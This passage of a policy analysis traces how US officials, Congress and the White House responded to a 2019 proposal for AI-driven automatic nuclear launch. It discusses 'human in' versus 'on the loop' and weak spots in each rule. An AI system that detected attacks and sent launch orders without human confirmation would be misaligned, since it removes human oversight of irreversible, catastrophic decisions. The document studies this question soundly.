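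Shanahan's reasons were that the use of nuclear weapons is "the ultimate human decision" and that the technology was still immature and needed a lot of testing. Improvements in AI weaken only the second reason, and he repeated the first in his 2025 article.

Shanahan spoke while the department was loosening its general language about human control. Officials had begun to replace "human in the loop", meaning a person who must act before a weapon fires, with "human on the loop", meaning a person who supervises and can step in. This was partly because fields such as cyber defence move too fast for anyone to approve each action. Lowther and McGiffin make much the same argument about nuclear attack, but Shanahan refused to extend it to nuclear weapons.

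However, his centre had no part in modernising NC3, so he could not speak for the people who would have built the system, and another office could have pursued the idea without him. The centre was starting with low-risk projects, such as predicting helicopter engine breakdowns and mapping natural disasters, and planned to move on to intelligence analysis and targeting the next year.

Shanahan also told the conference that AI could help apply lethal force once a person had decided to use it, but he was talking about conventional weapons at that point. He objected to AI in nuclear command generally, so it is hard to read his remark as allowing Lowther and McGiffin's system, even if a supporter might say that a president who approves responses in advance has made the decision to use force.

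### What Hyten said about AI

People sometimes contrast a remark by General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, with Shanahan's. Asked how AI would affect NC3, Hyten replied, "I think AI can play an important part." Reiner and Wehsener quoted this sentence in November 2019 as evidence that officials were debating the matter.

Hyten made the remark in an April 2018 interview, 16 months before the article appeared, so he was not responding to it. According to Breaking Defense's *STRATCOM’s Hyten On B-21, Columbia Class, NC3* (2018), he added that anything nuclear "has to have people in place at critical points". He also said that there could be no mistakes and that "somebody has to check".

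Hyten also described how he responds to missile alerts, which reach him often because so many countries fire smaller rockets. He first asks whether the alert is valid, meaning whether the radars, satellites and other sensors are working properly. "That's why you have humans at the radars", he said. This puts people in the "detect" step, which Lowther and McGiffin would have given to software.

He had just sent the chairman of the Joint Chiefs the operational requirements for the next generation of NC3, so he had considered the subject before he answered. He also shared part of Lowther and McGiffin's worry, telling senators in 2019 that hypersonic weapons might halve a president's warning time. His remarks fit the modest tool they describe late in their article, which would help officers work faster, but rule out a machine that launches on its own findings.

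### The Air University reprint

Air University reposted the full article on its website without introduction or comment, and with a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. The repost is therefore weak evidence of Air Force approval.

A simpler explanation is that the reprint was routine professional reading for officers. McGiffin was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology, which is part of Air University, so the university was circulating the work of one of its own staff. The same news section carries ordinary official items about nuclear forces, such as Air University's *Stratcom Commander Discusses Strategic Deterrence Mission*, in which Hyten praises the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review.

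It does show that the people who ran the website thought the article suitable for an Air Force audience, even after other publications had called it terrible. But a university does not set nuclear policy or buy command systems, so even an explicit endorsement would not have committed anyone to the proposal.

### The 2022 promise of a human in the loop

The Biden administration set the first formal rule in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a public statement of its nuclear policy. Under the review, the United States will always keep a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

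The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning that reaches the president, so software could not be the only judge of whether an attack had begun. "Executing" extends it to sending and carrying out orders. Together, the two words exclude the four-step process of 2019, in which AI detects the attack, selects the response and directs the forces. They still allow a president to choose a response beforehand, provided that people confirm the attack and carry out the order. The review does not define the loop, so it leaves open how much an officer would have to check before approving what a machine reports.

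The review also contradicts Lowther and McGiffin's premise. It states that a president would have time for full deliberation "in the most plausible scenarios that concern policy leaders today", so the United States does not rely on launch under attack and expects its forces to "withstand an initial attack". This approach resembles the first of the four options in the 2019 article.

Lowther and McGiffin could fairly reply that they worried about the less plausible scenarios, such as a surprise attack on Washington with missiles fired from just offshore. A government also has reason to express confidence in its command network even if its officials have doubts, because admitting weakness might encourage an attack.

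The review binds the Department of Defense only as long as the president wants it to, and a new administration can replace it without Congress's approval.

### Congress in 2023 and 2024

In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, three Democrats and a Republican, introduced a bill to deny federal money to any autonomous weapon system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The ban would have bound the Pentagon under any president, but Congress did not pass it.

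Congress adopted a milder measure in December 2024 as section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, the yearly law that sets defence policy. According to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's archive, American policy is that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These safeguards include checks that a message really comes from the command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

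Section 1638 is a weak rule. Its official heading, as listed by the Emerging Technology Observatory, begins "Sense of Congress", the usual label for an opinion with no legal force. The sentence about safeguards is a statement of policy, which is a little firmer, but its "should" makes it advice, and it sets no penalty. Alongside the warning, Congress welcomed some uses of AI, such as modelling how weapons work so that scientists can maintain the stockpile.

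The advocacy group Encode worked with the armed services committees on the provision. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes it as keeping final authorisation "firmly under human control", though the text does not go that far. Encode also calls it the country's first policy on AI in NC3, although the Posture Review had addressed the same subject two years earlier.

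Section 1638 protects the last step of a nuclear response much better than the first two. If software detected an attack, matched it to a plan the president had approved in advance and sent an Emergency Action Message to the silos, two officers in each launch centre would still have to turn their keys. That is a positive human action in the execution of a president's decision, so a lawyer could argue that the system complied with the section. Another might answer that an order composed by software does not come from the command authorities.

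### The statement with China

President Biden met President Xi Jinping of China in Lima on 16 November 2024. Afterwards both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The statement is political, and neither country can enforce it. It does not define human control or provide a way to check compliance, and Russia, which still operates Perimeter, had no part in it. A president who had approved a list of responses could claim to have kept control of the decision, so it is largely unclear whether Lowther and McGiffin's plan would violate the statement.

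China has since publicly accepted the same limit on nuclear launch as the United States, which weakens Lowther's argument that competition with Russia and China may force the United States to adopt technologies its leaders now reject. The promise is easy to make because nobody can verify it, but it makes a race to automate launch somewhat harder to justify in public.

Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, wants governments to go further. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because there are no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms. He urged Presidents Trump and Xi to open talks on the subject at their planned September summit. He wants the nuclear powers to build automatic "firebreaks" into their command systems to block AI-enabled actions that lead towards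 nuclear escalation. He also proposes that military officials report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and that independent auditors check their practices.

### The Trump administration's memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, is the present administration's main statement on military AI. It does not mention nuclear weapons.

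The memorandum does, however, cancel the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". The guidance issued with Biden's memorandum in October 2024 had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove the human from the loop in presidential nuclear decisions, in nearly the same words as the Posture Review. If that prohibition was cancelled too, the executive branch lost its most explicit rule on the subject. The memorandum neither repeats nor withdraws the Posture Review's commitment.

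The remaining requirements in the new text are more general. AI systems must be "steerable, and controllable", and their adoption must respect the chain of command, which the memorandum defines as a "properly designated succession of individuals". Software is not an individual, so on a natural reading it cannot hold authority to order a launch. But if the president, who is at the top of the chain, had chosen the response in advance, the software might count as a tool for carrying out the president's order.

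*Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet*, an August 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, interprets the memorandum as a promise to move faster without breaking the chain of command. Its headline attributes to Trump a statement about the bomb that the memorandum does not contain.

Observers also disagree about the memorandum's general direction. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing rapid adoption. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes a turn towards caution compared with the administration's earlier directives, because the memorandum requires rigorous testing and forbids unlawful surveillance. Both are partly right, since the administration has added testing requirements but dropped Biden's list of forbidden uses. For nuclear weapons, the loss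 of the list probably matters more, because a system that passes testing could still be used in launch decisions unless that use is prohibited.

The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, its rule on autonomous weapons. A classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" was due by the same date, so any requirements it sets for nuclear command will not be public.

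Trump's memorandum also makes AI companies a less likely safeguard. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' February 2026 roundtable suggested that companies should draw their own red lines against giving AI nuclear launch authority. That month, Klare writes, the AI company Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its model Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. In response, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", and the dispute went to court. Under the June memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can disable a system the armed forces depend on, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. A supplier that objected to a nuclear use could refuse to sell its system but could do little after delivering it.

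No new posture document has filled the gap so far. Pentagon officials have previewed a nuclear strategy review, but the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* reports that the review emphasizes tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range or less powerful and meant for regional wars.

### Strategic Command's position

STRATCOM has become steadily more enthusiastic about AI but still rejects automatic launch. General Anthony Cotton, who led the command until late 2025, expected AI to strengthen nuclear command systems but held that a human must stay in the loop. In Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems*, he presents human control as a way to "maximize the adoption of these capabilities". In his view, people will accept AI in nuclear command more readily if a person remains responsible.

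Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech that Kimball gave in Italy in July, quotes later statements by the command. In October 2024, the head of STRATCOM spoke of the "decision advantage" that advanced AI provides. The present commander said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help the command analyse and interpret "vast data streams".

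This may be a large change, but the work the commander describes is analysis. The change is also compatible with Scharre and Depp's finding that nuclear operations are a lower priority in the Pentagon's AI plans, because much of STRATCOM's daily work is the planning and intelligence that any large headquarters does.

The Federation of American Scientists' roundtable offers a way to place such statements. Its participants sorted the possible uses of AI in nuclear forces into eight groups:

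- research and development
- situation monitoring, including early warning
- decision-making
- planning
- communications
- diagnostics and maintenance
- force management
- force direction

Only the last group includes Lowther and McGiffin's system. That group ranges from sturdier communication links to what the participants called "a fully AI-enabled automated launch authority", and the system belongs at the automated extreme. The uses that STRATCOM's commanders have described in public belong mostly to monitoring and planning. The participants considered AI in decision-making an extreme risk, even when it only supports the people who decide.

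Air Force and Space Force officials took a similar position in 2025. According to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, they want AI to speed up decisions and help deliver orders quickly and securely, which is also the purpose of Lowther and McGiffin's more modest tool. They also stress that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons.

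Yet these officials want people "in or at least on the loop", which is a weaker promise than the one in the Posture Review. With a human on the loop, a system could proceed unless somebody stopped it. That may be good enough for most military tasks, but for a nuclear response within six minutes it would come close to the 2019 proposal, except that a person could cancel the launch. The officials probably did not have launch in mind when they said "on", since they ruled out a machine deciding alone, but much depends on definitions that nobody has published.

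In *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, the Federation of American Scientists asks STRATCOM and the Pentagon's nuclear policy office to assess the hazards of AI before it takes on a larger role in early warning and decision support. These hazards include automation bias, software weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, and false output from AI models.

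### The Senate's proposed ban

Congress did not immediately return to the question. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, and the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* lists no rule on AI among the act's main nuclear provisions. The act does have a separate subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

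The strongest measure so far is in the Senate's bill for fiscal year 2027, which the Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June 2026. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the measure would categorically forbid the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Much of the text comes from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft.

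If it passed, the ban would be law, so the Pentagon could not drop it when administrations changed. A president might object that Congress cannot limit the commander in chief's authority over nuclear weapons, but the ban would restrict what a machine may do, and the president could still order a launch in person at any time.

The same draft would require that people be able to supervise autonomous weapons, interrupt them and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to record how the systems select targets and keep a register of failures and near misses. A testing office would check that the systems work under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request this year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

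The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's 2 June proposal to ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, so software could still draw up the plans a president would choose from. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the draft also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks without explaining what that judgment would involve.

The bill is not yet law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) went onto the Senate's calendar on 15 June. On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the version passed by the full House with the committee's draft. Both chambers would have to agree on the ban before it could become law.

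| Measure | Force | Whom it binds | Responses chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Policy that a president can replace | Department of Defense | Possible if people confirm the attack and carry out the order |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Statement of policy with no penalty | Nobody in particular | Arguably possible if crews still act |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Political commitment | Neither government legally | Not addressed |
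| Trump memorandum, 2026 | Presidential order | Executive agencies | Not addressed |
| Senate draft, 2026 | Law, if Congress passes it | The military | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because Lowther and McGiffin divide the decision between the president and the software. Suppose a president orders that plan A should follow any attack on the silos, and software then reports such an attack and sends the order. The president might be said to have decided conditionally to launch, but only the software would have judged that the condition was met, and a mistake in that judgment would start a war. The ban was probably meant to forbid this, and its wording would support that reading. Requiring a person to confirm every attack before an order goes out would remove the doubt, but it would also take away most of the time the system was supposed to save.

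### The options officials did pursue

US policy has moved closer to some of the three alternatives to automation that Lowther and McGiffin offered. One alternative, "equivalent danger," involved nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines and ground-launched missiles near Russia and China. The 2026 act requires a first limited deployment of the Navy's nuclear cruise missile by September 2032, two years ahead of the earlier schedule. The Senate committee's draft for 2027 recommends new ground-launched and air-launched tactical nuclear weapons.

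There are also signs of interest in their second option, better warning before a launch. In *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a June 2026 article for The New Republic, Daniel Boguslaw examined government documents, contracts and commanders' statements and concluded that AI is entering the systems that the military uses to predict nuclear launches and to stop missiles before they leave the ground, which planners call "left of launch". The methods for stopping missiles include cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes on launchers. The resemblance is only partial because Lowther and McGiffin had a president's nuclear first strike in mind, but a wrong prediction could be dangerous in either case.

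Congress has protected the weapons that put a president under the most time pressure. The 2026 act permanently requires the Air Force to deploy at least 400 ICBMs and keep all 450 launch facilities, a rule that Congress used to renew every year.

None of this shows that officials were following the article. The phrase "left of launch" goes back at least to a 2014 memo by the heads of the Army and Navy, and the Navy's missile has its own long history in Congress.

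### Whether the article influenced any of this

Shanahan's remark is the only official statement that clearly responds to Lowther and McGiffin. Hyten spoke before they wrote their article. The Posture Review makes its promise in a discussion of accidental and unauthorised use, and does not mention the article. Encode attributes section 1638 to its own work with Congress, and the Arms Control Association traces the Senate's ban to the 2023 bill. That bill appeared a few months after the release of ChatGPT made AI a general public concern, which is more likely to have prompted it than a magazine article from 2019.

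The article may still have helped indirectly by giving people who wanted a ban a real proposal to cite, as Schwartz and Horowitz do. The rules came after the article, but there is no public evidence that it caused them.

Reiner and Wehsener suggested instead that debate within the government had influenced the article. They thought it showed that "there is likely an intense internal debate," strong enough to become public. Besides Hyten's remark, they cited a call by the director of STRATCOM's NC3 Enterprise Center to recruit more data scientists and AI specialists, among other engineers. They also noted that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had a task force on leadership command systems that was looking at the effects of new kinds of AI.

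This evidence makes it quite likely that officials were discussing where AI might be useful in NC3, but it is only weak evidence that they were considering automatic launch. A command can hire AI specialists to maintain radios or search intelligence reports, and Hyten insisted on human checks in the same interview. None of the designers whom Reiner and Wehsener met mentioned plans for deep learning in NC3 systems.

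Lowther and McGiffin worked on courses for the Air Force NC3 Center, so they were at least talking to people inside the nuclear command and control system, who may have shared their worry about having less time to respond to an attack. But Lowther never claimed that officials had suggested AI as a remedy.

### What secrecy hides

Public records show what officials are willing to promise and what Congress has forbidden, but not the president's prepared war plans, the procedures for passing authority down if leaders die, or the contents of this year's classified annex. The government kept presidents' Cold War delegations of launch authority secret for decades, so a historian relying on official statements at the time would have been wrong about an important part of the command system.

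Members of the Senate Armed Services Committee receive classified briefings, and members of both parties accepted a ban on AI launch decisions in 2026. This is some indirect evidence against a programme to build such a system, since they probably would not have accepted the ban if they knew of one and supported it.

Another reason a secret American dead hand is unlikely is that it could not deter Russia and China, as the proposal intended, unless they knew about it. The United States might tell them privately, though, so the lack of an announcement does not rule one out.
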